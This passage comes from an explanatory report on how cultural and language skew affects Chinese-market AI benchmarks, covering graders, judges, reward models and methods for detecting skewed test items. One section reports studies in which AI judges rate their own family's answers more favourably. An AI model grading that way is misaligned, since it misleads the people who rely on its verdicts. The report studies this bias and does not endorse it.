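Guo and colleagues then trained small models to prefer the answers that native speakers had rated highest. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a general set of preferences translated from English. These were the average scores on questions about Chinese culture:

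| Model | Before training | General preferences | Native preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.61 |

All four models did better with native preferences, but the table doesn't show that Chinese users have unusual tastes. CARE's questions are about culture and UltraFeedback's generally aren't, so the models could have improved by learning about culture. In another experiment, Llama did better on Chinese culture after training on a mix of Chinese and foreign topics than after training on the same amount of Chinese material alone. That would be surprising if the models benefited only from learning distinctively Chinese tastes.

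To separate the two explanations, American and Chinese raters could judge the same answers to ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a message to a friend, professionally translated for each group. If both groups preferred the same answers, different preferences would not explain a model's weakness in China.

### Politically restricted topics

On some political questions, users in different markets may want opposite answers. A user in Taipei and an official in Beijing, for example, would probably disagree about which models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty well. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models out of 10 on such questions, apparently giving higher scores to answers that treat Taiwan as separate from the People's Republic. GPT-5.2 scored 10 in both Chinese and English, while Kimi K2.5 scored 2 in Chinese and 1 in English.

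The developer seems to have mattered more than the language of the prompt. DeepSeek's chat model scored 5 in Chinese and 1 in English, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher in English (10) than in Chinese (8). Most differences between languages were only one or two points, so they could easily change with another set of questions.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, investigated where such leanings come from. In seven families of small open models, three Western and four Chinese, they compared each base model with the version its developer had trained further for chat. They gave the models accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and made them choose which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and order so that a model couldn't appear biased merely by favouring the first option.

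Favour towards China was measured in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 before chat training to +2.91 afterwards, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. In six of the seven families, chat training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country. The exception was Yi, a Chinese model that moved slightly against China. Only Qwen ended up strongly favourable to China, so knowing that a model is Chinese is a poor guide to how it will answer.

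Changing the prompts from English to Chinese had mixed effects:

| Chat model | Developer's country | Shift towards China |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France | +2.64 |
| Yi | China | +0.88 |
| LLaMA 3 | US | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 | US | +0.61 |
| GLM 4 | China | +0.25 |
| Baichuan 2 | China | −0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 | China | −0.99 |

Five models moved towards China and two moved away, a split that could easily be due to chance. Mistral shifted the most, but its result is among the least reliable. In English, it gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9%, so the measurement leaves out most of what it might have said. The chat models didn't shift significantly more than their base versions, so Bladon and Bent can't say that chat training generally makes models more sensitive to Chinese prompts.

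These studies require models to answer political questions, but people mostly ask assistants about other things. Of the 1,000 disliked answers in UXBench, only nine (0.9%) involved a refusal or another safety problem. Even if all nine were political, political refusals would explain very little of the dissatisfaction.

That figure could understate the problem. An evasive answer might count as incomplete rather than as a refusal, and UXBench's filter for harmful content may have removed some political conversations. Users who expect a Chinese assistant to avoid a topic may also not ask about it. But politics still made up only about 2% of requests for information in the mostly English prompts classified for WildSeek, where users are less likely to have that expectation. If 2% of a test's queries were political and restrictions made half of the answers to them fail, a model's average score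 would drop by one percentage point.

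## Does the grader add a skew of its own?

A model's score can change a great deal depending on which grader scores the same answers. Hong and colleagues compared UXBench's reward model with three general models acting as judges. Each figure below is the percentage of a model's answers that the grader accepted as good.

| Model that wrote the answers | UXBench's reward model | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
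|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30.8% | 78.3% | 95.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1% | 41.5% | 97.3% | 95.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.6% | 40.5% | 96.3% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49.7% | 42.8% | 94.4% | 83.6% |
| Hunyuan 3 Preview | 48.8% | 37.7% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5% | 44.3% | 93.8% | 82.3% |

Some of these differences only reflect how strict the grader is. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted more than 90% of every model's answers, which raises all the scores without necessarily changing their order. But strictness can't explain the results for GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.2, because GLM-5.1 leads by 26 points under the reward model and trails by 38 when GPT-5.2 is the judge. At least one of those graders must be a poor measure of what users like.

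### Judging the same answers in Chinese

A judge might be less accurate in Chinese. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested this with a method called Judge-LS. It starts from LLMBar, a set of 419 English instructions, each with two answers, one of which follows the instruction objectively better. A GPT model, told to preserve any mistakes, translated every instruction and both answers into Chinese, and also into a mix of Chinese and English. Four judges then saw each pair in both orders and picked the better answer or called a tie.

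Yin also showed the judges the better answer beside its Chinese translation. The two have the same content, so the right verdict is a tie. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred one version anyway.

| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in mixed text | Verdicts changed from English to Chinese | Preferred the English version | Preferred the Chinese version |
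|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% | 2.6% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

All four judges, including DeepSeek's, were most accurate in English, but none preferred English answers. When they picked a winner where they should have called a tie, they chose the Chinese version more often.

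Some of the changed verdicts have causes other than Chinese. Even in English, swapping the order of the two answers changed 12.1% of judges' verdicts on average. Yin did not include a reworded English version, so any rewording might have caused some of the changes. But if Chinese were no harder than English, about as many verdicts should have become right as became wrong. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the published percentages imply that about 85 verdicts became wrong and only 33 became right.

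The translations may also have contributed. If the GPT model corrected a mistake in the weaker answer while translating it, a judge that called a tie would be marked wrong for a reasonable verdict. An automatic check flagged 19 items with suspicious changes in length or numbers, and excluding them lowered the share of changed verdicts only slightly. No bilingual reader checked the meaning of the rest.

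### Why instability is different from bias

An unstable judge makes mistakes in both directions, while a biased one makes them mostly in one assistant's favour. Suppose assistant A gives the better answer to 60% of a test's questions and assistant B to the other 40%. A judge that gets a random 20% of verdicts wrong would give A a win rate of

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 56%.

A's lead shrinks, but A still wins, and adding questions would make the result more certain. Now suppose a biased judge gets every question right except for a fifth of those that A should win, which it gives to B. A's win rate falls to

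0.60 × 0.80 = 48%.

B now ranks first, although this judge made mistakes on only 12% of the questions. Adding more questions would make the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

Instability can turn into bias. Yin read a sample of the disagreements and noticed that some judges gave more weight to fluency after translation and less to whether an answer followed the instruction. That would favor an assistant that writes fluent Chinese but ignores part of the request. Judge-LS compares answers in pairs, so it doesn't show whether a judge that scores answers one at a time would give an answer and its translation the same score.

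*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did find a preference for English. Seven judges were given a right and a wrong answer to exam questions, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 languages, including Chinese. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer. When it was in the other language, some still favoured English and others favoured the answer in the question's language. The study didn't allow ties, so a judge that couldn't tell which answer was right had to choose on some other basis, and language was an obvious one. This may explain much of the difference from Yin's result.

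Both answers in a Chinese benchmark are normally in Chinese, so results from pairs written in a single language are more useful here. On such pairs, Zhou and colleagues found that judges lost more accuracy outside English in subjects such as psychology, business and economics than in mathematics and engineering. Judges may therefore be weakest on the questions that depend most on local knowledge.

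The problem extends beyond Chinese. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave LLM judges the same material in different languages and treated each language's verdicts as a separate rater's. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), gives Fu and Liu's average kappa as about 0.3.

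### Judging taste in writing

In Judge-LS, one answer is known to be better, but many requests have no objectively best answer. A New Year message can follow every instruction and still sound flat. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested graders on this kind of difference with WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. They removed texts with serious errors of grammar or fact, and trained annotators scored the rest for creativity, style and emotional effect. A grader is correct if it picks the text the annotators scored higher, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

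| Grader | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, the best reward model | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro, the best judge in English | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge in Chinese | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Average of all 14 general judges | 55.5% | 52.0% |

Twelve of the 14 general judges did better in English. The two exceptions, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3-235B, are Chinese, but so are ByteDance's Doubao models, which did better in English. The gap was much wider than average for practical documents such as thank-you letters, apologies and job applications, the genre closest to the message to the boss. On these, the judges averaged 61.7% in English and 46.5% in Chinese, which is no better than guessing.

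These gaps don't measure the effect of language alone, because the Chinese questions are not translations of the English ones. Two writing instructors adapted the questions to Chinese conventions, and different people scored the texts (seven for Chinese and four for English). Length may also have made the English pairs easier. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, while the Chinese averages were closer, at 1,874 and 1,458. A grader that picked texts by length alone would probably have scored better in English.

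Some graders are more accurate on Chinese questions than on English ones. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether graders could pick the best of four answers to questions about ten cultures. Qwen3-235B was right on 81.4% of the Chinese questions and 71.5% of the English ones, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 78.3% and 71.5%. A reward model based on Llama did better in English, with 77.5% against 71.9% in Chinese. The questions again differed between languages, so the figures are more useful for comparing graders on one culture than for comparing cultures.

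A grader may score well on such a test while relying on superficial features. Zhang and colleagues took answers about Chinese, Arabic and Spanish culture and changed either the cultural fact or something superficial, such as the wording or language. The best graders reacted mostly to the changed fact, but weaker ones reacted more to the superficial changes, so they could prefer a well-phrased answer that described the wrong custom.

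### Do judges favour their own family?

A judge may also prefer answers from models made by its own developer. Hong and colleagues tested this by having three models judge pairs of answers to 500 UXBench queries. Each judgment either favored one answer or was a tie.

| Pair | Judge | First model wins | Second model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2% | 83.8% |
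| Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | 16.6% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.0% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.4% | 74.2% |

When GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the same pairing, each chose its own side about four times in five, so they can't both be right. Claude Opus 4.7 chose its own answers less than half the time, and Hong and colleagues concluded that it underrates its own model family.

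That conclusion is doubtful, because a low win rate could also mean that Claude's answers were worse. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show how misleading the raw rate can be. They had four families of open models judge one another's answers and first measured favouritism the usual way, by comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. Qwen looked heavily biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi looked neutral, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

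The better comparison keeps the answers the same and changes the judge. If s(j, f) is the support that judge j gives to answers from family f, then

favouritism of family f = s(f, f) − average of s(j, f) over the other judges.

By this measure, Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 points, Llama by 3.4 and Gemma by 8.4. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could more easily predict the wording of their own family's answers, and adjusting for this removed about 61% of the estimated effect.

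The same comparison gives a different result for Claude on UXBench. When Claude's answers were paired with GPT-5.1's, Claude gave its own answers 41.2% of the wins, while GPT-5.2 gave them 16.6%. When they were paired with Gemini 3.1 Pro's, the figures were 24.4% from Claude and 15.0% from Gemini. Claude therefore judged its own answers more favourably than the rival judges did. However, the only other judge of each pair came from the competing model's family, so the gap may come entirely from that judge's bias towards its own family's answers. Settling this would require judges from families that had no answer in the comparison.

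Newer Claude models seem to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from American doctors, and each model then ranked all the answers without knowing who wrote them. All eight, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, ranked their own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The questions were medical and in English, so the effect on everyday Chinese queries could be larger or smaller. AlignBench uses GPT-4 as its grader, so it may give OpenAI's models a similar advantage.

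### A grader trained on Chinese users

A benchmark's designers can train a grader on users' reactions instead of relying on a general model's preferences, but suitable Chinese data is scarce. *Cheems* trained reward models on existing human preference datasets, found a large gap between the best English and the best Chinese datasets, and called for better Chinese data.

Hong and colleagues built the grader by training Hunyuan 3, a Tencent model, on 8,547 liked and 8,559 disliked answers from Yuanbao's May 2026 logs. They did not filter these examples with another language model or select them by hand. The test conversations come from January to March, so the grader can't have been trained on them.

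They then compared the grader with 26 general models on UX Judge, the task of predicting whether a user liked an answer:

| Grader | All answers | Liked answers recognised | Disliked answers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UXBench's reward model | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4% | 91.6% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |

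The trained grader's overall lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is 38 answers out of 2,000, small enough that luck may explain part of it. More importantly, the trained grader catches more of the disliked answers. General models approve too many answers, and DeepSeek V3 approved almost every one.

These figures describe the grader's accuracy only on Yuanbao's answers. UX Eval uses the grader on answers from 26 other models, which Yuanbao users never reacted to, so the error rates may not carry over. On UX Judge, the grader wrongly accepted 27.6% of the answers that users had disliked, yet on UX Eval it accepted only 24.0% of all GPT-5 mini's answers. Either nearly all of GPT-5 mini's answers were bad, or the grader judges other models' answers differently from Yuanbao's. The first explanation is hard to believe because GPT-5 mini answers ordinary questions competently.

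Hong and colleagues therefore also had five evaluators compare answers without knowing which model had written them, with 30 pairs in each of three settings. Like the people who guessed users' feedback on Yuanbao's answers, each had worked for more than three years in customer service call centres in mainland China. They preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro to the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 73.3% of the time, and to Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro 63.0% of the time. The reward model ranks these models in the same order. In the third setting, each pair contained one answer that the reward model had accepted and one that it had rejected. The evaluators' choices matched the reward model's 83.3% of the time, while those of a general model comparing answers directly matched only 46.7% of the time.

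With 30 pairs, the 83.3% has a margin of error of roughly 13 points. Neither of the named match-ups includes a GPT or Claude model, whose scores are the most disputed, so the check doesn't show whether people in China would reject as many of GPT-5.2's answers as the grader did. Call-centre staff may also, out of professional habit, value a polite, efficient reply more than a student who wants to chat late at night would.

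### Better fit or built-in taste?

The case for such a grader is that it learned from the people whose satisfaction the score is meant to describe. If Yuanbao's users dislike long explanations of what went wrong, a useful score should be lower for answers that include them. A grader that reflected American tastes would be less useful to Tencent for evaluating its own product, even if it were better at spotting factual errors.

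The same property is a defect for a reader outside China, because the score reflects both what the model can do and what Yuanbao's users like, and the percentage alone doesn't separate the two. Agreement with human evaluators doesn't remove this problem when everyone involved comes from the same market.

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. Five American and five mainland Chinese raters scored 626 images of food, clothing and buildings on questions of taste. One subject was convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality and people in China with fresh meals. Raters agreed well within each group, but the correlation between the two groups' scores was −0.12. A grader could match one group almost perfectly and be useless for the other. The researchers chose many of the items because they expected the groups to disagree, so the correlation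 for ordinary queries should be far higher.

The same study suggests that a judge model's country of origin makes little difference to whose ratings it matches. Six models, three American and three Chinese, rated the images, and on average all six came closer to the Chinese raters, largely because the models rarely gave low scores and the Chinese raters were more generous on the disputed items. Models from Chinese developers were closer to the Chinese raters by only about 0.1 on a five-point scale. Training on user feedback may matter more than the developer's nationality, but Lee and colleagues did not test a grader trained that way.

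UXBench's grader, a reward model built on Hunyuan 3, could also favour its own family. Among the 17 models scored by all four graders compared earlier, Hunyuan 3 Preview ranks 9th under both the reward model and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 14th under Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16th under GPT-5.2. These rankings could reflect favouritism by the reward model, or the American graders' scores could underestimate how well Hunyuan 3 Preview suits Yuanbao's users.

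It is also unclear whether the grader reflects the preferences of people in China generally or only those of Yuanbao's users. Its training examples come from people who use Yuanbao and press its feedback buttons, and every answer they reacted to was written in Yuanbao's style. The GPT models' low scores on UXBench are not enough to show that people in China dislike OpenAI's answers, because Chinese visitors to FlagEval-Arena put OpenAI's o1-mini first in 2025. That comparison is limited, though, because FlagEval-Arena tested different models and showed visitors two answers at a time.

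The same grader scored the answers to Arena-Hard, WildBench and AlpacaEval, so any preference it learned from Yuanbao's users can affect those scores too. Hong and colleagues do not report checking the grader against the reactions of English-speaking users.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by training two more graders in the same way, one on feedback from another Chinese assistant's users and one on feedback from an American assistant's users. All three would score the same answers. If the two Chinese graders agreed with each other but not with the American one, the difference would probably come from the market. If the two Chinese graders disagreed with each other as much as with the American one, UXBench's scores would mostly reflect Yuanbao.

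## How is cultural skew in a test set found?

Even with a perfect grader, a test can favour some models through its choice of questions. A test is culturally skewed if it over-represents one culture's knowledge, norms or tastes relative to the users the score is meant to describe. Measuring skew therefore means knowing both what the test questions require and what those users ask. A test in which half the questions depend on knowledge of China might suit Yuanbao's users but be badly skewed for Chinese speakers in Singapore. Researchers developed most of the available methods on exam questions, and some need a lot of adapting before they work on user queries.

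### Asking people to label the questions

MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice benchmark with questions in 57 subjects, from anatomy to American history. Its questions come from English-language sources, but developers often translate them to test models in other languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) examined how much of the benchmark depends on local knowledge. They took 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and asked 200 people to review them in English.

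At least three people reviewed each question and marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a particular culture, a particular region or a dialect of English. A question received a tag if at least half of its reviewers chose it, and counted as culturally sensitive if it received any of the three tags. By this rule, 792 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture tags and East Asia for 3.1%, while North America accounted for 64.5% of the region tags.

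The voting rule can raise or lower the number of questions counted as sensitive. With four reviewers, two votes for the same tag are enough to make a question sensitive, even if the other two reviewers disagree. But votes for different tags aren't combined. If one of three reviewers chooses culture, another chooses region and the third chooses nothing, the question counts as neutral, although two of the three thought it needed local knowledge.

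A small detail of wording can also make many questions sensitive. All 50 questions in the subject Moral Scenarios were sensitive, which Singh and colleagues attribute to an instruction that mentions moral standards in the US. That phrase seems to account for 6% of all the sensitive questions.

They then ranked 14 models in each of 42 languages, and compared the ranking on all 2,850 questions with the rankings on the sensitive and neutral ones. These are the averages across languages:

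| Subset | Questions | Changes in rank | Places moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2,058 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Culturally sensitive | 792 | 5.7 | 7.3 |

Chinese and Hindi were the languages most affected by the sensitive questions. This is weaker evidence that cultural content changes rankings than it seems, because much of the difference between the sensitive and neutral results follows from the sizes of the two subsets. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so a model's score on them must be close to its overall score. If a model answers 60% of the neutral questions and 70% of the sensitive ones correctly, its overall score is 62.8%, which is 7.2 points below its sensitive score and 2.8 points above its neutral score. The first gap is 2.6 times the second for every model because there are 2.6 times as many neutral questions as sensitive ones (2,058 and 792). The ratio would be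 the same if the researchers had split the questions at random into subsets of these sizes.

The subsets also cover different subjects. The humanities supply 55.8% of the sensitive questions and 10.1% of the neutral ones. Science, technology and mathematics supply 2.9% of the sensitive questions and 45.0% of the neutral ones. A model that is better at history than at physics will therefore rank higher on the sensitive questions than on the neutral ones, whether or not it knows more about the United States. A stricter check would compare the sensitive subset with many random sets of 792 questions that have the same mix of subjects.

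A smaller version of the benchmark removes the difference in size by using 200 questions of each kind. Singh and colleagues still found that model rankings changed more on the culturally sensitive half, particularly in languages with little training data. In Chinese, however, rankings changed equally on both halves, with two of the seven models moving by one place on each.

Reviewers may miss cultural assumptions they share with the person who wrote a query. For example, a reviewer in Beijing may see nothing local in the earlier question about which hospital department treats dizziness. Chinese speakers from Malaysia or Taiwan would be more likely to notice the assumption, so a review panel should probably include some of them.

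### Asking a model to label them

Labelling thousands of queries by hand is expensive, but a language model can do it in minutes. In *MUBENCH*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to check translations of 12 English benchmarks into 61 languages. For each item, they showed it the English text and the translation, and asked whether the cultural context would definitely change the meaning or the correct answer in the new language. They told it to answer no if it was unsure.

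GPT-4o flagged about 2% of the translated MMLU items, whereas people had called 28% culturally sensitive. The two figures measure different things. A question about the American Civil War requires local knowledge, but its correct answer is the same in Chinese. Anyone estimating the share of local queries in a Chinese test would need to count questions that require local knowledge, because the main concern is whether a model has that knowledge rather than whether a translation works.

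Human experts then checked some of GPT-4o's decisions. These are the results for five of the languages:

| Language | Items checked | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged items that experts also marked | Unflagged items that experts marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1,849 | 706 | 54.0% | 16.0% |
| Dutch | 1,667 | 653 | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| Japanese | 1,850 | 848 | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| Spanish | 1,745 | 669 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
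| Indonesian | 2,452 | 1,193 | 2.3% | 0.4% |

In Indonesian, the experts agreed with only about 27 of GPT-4o's 1,193 flags. Han and colleagues found that it had applied a broader test than they asked for, often flagging items that involved religion, regional knowledge or obscure cultural references. In Dutch, its flags did not predict the experts' judgments, because the experts marked flagged and unflagged items equally often.

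GPT-4o and the experts agreed most on the Chinese items, but GPT-4o still flagged some items the experts didn't consider sensitive and missed others they did. The experts marked about 381 of the flagged items and 183 of the others as sensitive, so GPT-4o missed about a third of the items they marked. The experts may also have used different standards in different languages. The Chinese experts marked about 31% of their items and the Indonesian experts about 1%, a gap that seems too large to come only from differences between the items.

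The share of flagged items in these samples isn't an estimate of how common cultural content is, because Han and colleagues built the samples around items that GPT-4o had flagged. But the same kind of check could correct a model's count for UXBench. Suppose a model flags a share f of the queries. People then label a random sample of the flagged queries and another of the unflagged ones, and find that a share c of the first and a share m of the second are local. The estimated share of local queries is

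p = f × c + (1 − f) × m.

If the model flagged 10% of the queries, and c and m were 54% and 16% as in the Chinese sample, p would be 19.8%. Checking only the flagged queries would miss almost three quarters of the local ones. The values of c and m would be different for user queries and for newer models, so researchers would have to measure them again.

A more capable model may still have the same gaps as the models under test. Without information that the right answer to a question varies between Chinese cities, it has no basis for flagging the question.

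Han and colleagues deleted the flagged items, and if an item was flagged in one language, they deleted it in all the others. That is reasonable for a test meant to compare languages on shared content. But without its local queries, UXBench would no longer measure whether an assistant can help with much of daily life in China.

### Searching for keywords

A keyword search takes even less work, and anyone can repeat it and get the same result. In *ABench*, Yang, Leng and colleagues (2026) used one on their benchmark of 2,895 questions about values in a Chinese context. Each question gives the model a role, such as a diplomat or doctor, and is designed to lead it into defending something that conflicts with those values.

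The keyword list consists mainly of legal and political terms. It includes the Constitution, the Anti-Espionage Law, the State Council, "One Country, Two Systems", "Common Prosperity" and the "Lei Feng Spirit", which refers to a soldier whom the Communist Party holds up as a model of selfless service. The search found 581 questions, or 20% of the benchmark. They were very unevenly spread:

| Value | Questions with a keyword | All questions | Share |
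|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 199 | 352 | 56.5% |
| Rule of law | 21 | 60 | 35.0% |
| Equality | 138 | 435 | 31.7% |
| Freedom | 57 | 315 | 18.1% |
| Integrity | 8 | 217 | 3.7% |
| Security | 14 | 380 | 3.7% |

Most models scored very badly on human rights, and Yang and colleagues suggest that limited familiarity with Chinese law and society may be part of the reason. They call the analysis "indicative rather than conclusive" because it relies on keywords. The overall ranking also doesn't fit that explanation well. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 came first with 86.3 out of 100, well ahead of the best Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with 56.1. Baidu's ERNIE X1.1 came last with 23.4, though its training data probably included at least as much about Chinese law as Claude's. Scores seem to depend more on whether a model resists a misleading request than on how much it was trained on Chinese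 law and society.

A keyword search finds cultural content only when the question names it. In one ABench question, a police captain has to argue that voters in border counties should pass a security check before an election. Yang and colleagues explain that a good answer draws on China's Constitution and Election Law, but the shortened version they print mentions neither. It does contain the words "national security", but the keyword on the list is "National Security Law", which doesn't match.

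The same list would do much worse on user queries. It has no terms for the university entrance exam, housing provident funds or Spring Festival greetings, and UX Eval's queries are short, so there is little text to match. Adding such terms would help, but no list could catch local queries that don't mention China, such as the earlier one about a girl's normal weight. Keywords can also produce false matches, since "constitution" also appears in questions about the American constitution.

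A keyword count is best used as a rough minimum, after someone has removed the false matches. It is most useful for comparing two versions of the same test or quickly finding examples of a known topic.

### Comparing topics with real use

Labels and keywords describe a test's questions, but they don't show whether the mix matches what users need. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares benchmark questions with user needs directly, using a procedure that would also work for subjects other than climate change.

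They began with about 6,000 climate questions that people asked AI systems. Some came from the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M conversation collections, and the rest from ClimateQ&A, a French service for climate questions. For comparison, they took about 3,100 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks.

A language model proposed topics for each question and merged overlapping ones. The researchers refined the result into a list of 25, and the model then assigned each question up to three topics in order of relevance. A question with three topics counted one half toward the first, one third toward the second and one sixth toward the third. Adding these weights across a collection gives each topic's share of it.

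To compare two collections, they used cosine similarity. If a and b are the shares of the same topic in the two collections, then

similarity = sum of (a × b) / √(sum of a² × sum of b²).

The cosine similarity between the topic shares of a test and those of users' queries equals 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the two collections have no topic in common. For example, if a test is 50% medicine, 30% law and 20% writing, while users' queries are 20% medicine, 30% law and 50% writing, the similarity is 0.29/0.38, or about 0.76.

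The three collections of real questions had similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 with one another, but the benchmark was very different from all three. Its share of atmospheric science questions was about 63 percentage points higher than in real use. People often asked about climate policy and the switch to clean energy, which the benchmark barely covered.

Factual questions also made up about 60% of the benchmark, roughly 40 points more than in real use, where people more often wanted advice or help with writing. The difference remained among questions about atmospheric science alone, so the choice of topics doesn't fully explain it.

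The same procedure would work for comparing UXBench with a random sample of Yuanbao's traffic, as suggested earlier. Outside researchers don't have that traffic, but public forums might be a partial substitute. In the climate study, questions on Reddit had a similarity of at least 0.85 with each collection of questions to AI systems. Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site, might do the same for Mandarin queries. It would be less useful for judging what kinds of task users bring to an assistant, because people rarely ask a forum to do things like write a message to their boss.

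Topic comparison depends on how the researchers define the topics. Two tests could each be 20% medicine and have a similarity of 1, even if one covers American health insurance and the other Chinese hospitals. To detect cultural skew, researchers would have to divide a topic such as medicine into questions that depend on China, questions that depend on another country and questions that are the same everywhere. Someone would still have to label the queries, so topic comparison supplements the earlier methods.

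A test can also omit a topic and still have a high similarity. If users divide their queries equally among 20 topics and a test covers only 19 of them, in equal shares, the similarity is still 0.97, as high as between two collections of real climate questions. For small groups of users, such as Cantonese speakers, looking at each share separately is better.

The collections of conversations that a test set is compared against can also be skewed. Liu and colleagues note that the people in their collections had chosen to share their conversations, and that most of them wrote in English. Collections with the same bias will agree with one another, so agreement among the three doesn't show that they are representative.

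### Differential item functioning

The methods above examine the text of the questions, but skew can also be found by checking which models get each question right. Exam designers have long done this with human test-takers to find questions that show differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that they are harder for one group than its overall ability would predict. The same idea applies to two language versions of a question, where one version may be harder even after allowing for the overall difficulty of the test in that language.

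The simplest version uses the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that

P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This is the same curve that Arena uses to turn votes into a ranking, with a question in place of the opposing model.

Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. If a model has an ability of 0.5 and a question has a difficulty of 0 in English, the model's chance of answering correctly is σ(0.5), or 62%. If the Chinese version is 1.5 logits harder, the chance falls to σ(−1), or 27%.

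A question can seem harder in Chinese because translation changed it or because the models are weaker in Chinese. Scores alone can't separate these causes, because making every question one logit harder has the same effect as making every model one logit less able. Researchers therefore choose anchor items, questions they assume are equally difficult in both languages, and use them to line up the two languages' scales.

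Suppose the anchor items have an average difficulty of 0.2 in English and 0.6 in Chinese. Researchers treat the 0.4 difference as the models' general weakness in Chinese and subtract it from every Chinese difficulty. After this adjustment, a question whose difficulty rose from 0 in English to 1.9 in Chinese is 1.5 logits harder in Chinese, as in the example above, while one that rose from 1.0 to 1.4 is equally hard in both languages.

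In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied this method to 103 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The models answered 400 Global MMLU questions in seven languages. The anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages. The researchers tested each remaining question for a change from English, correcting for the large number of tests.

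On average across the six other languages, 31.8% of the tested questions showed significant DIF. The results by language were:

| Language | Questions with significant DIF | Average change in difficulty (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 |

Excluding Swahili lowers the average a great deal, to 24.3%. The figure for Chinese is very close to the figure for German, although Germany is culturally much closer than China to the English-speaking countries. This suggests that many of the changes come from translation in general rather than anything specific to China.

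A comparison by subject suggests the same conclusion. For each subject, the table below shows the share of questions that people labelled as culturally sensitive in Global MMLU and the share with significant DIF.

| Subject area | Culturally sensitive | Significant DIF |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 68.0% | 23.5% |
| Other | 64.0% | 28.2% |
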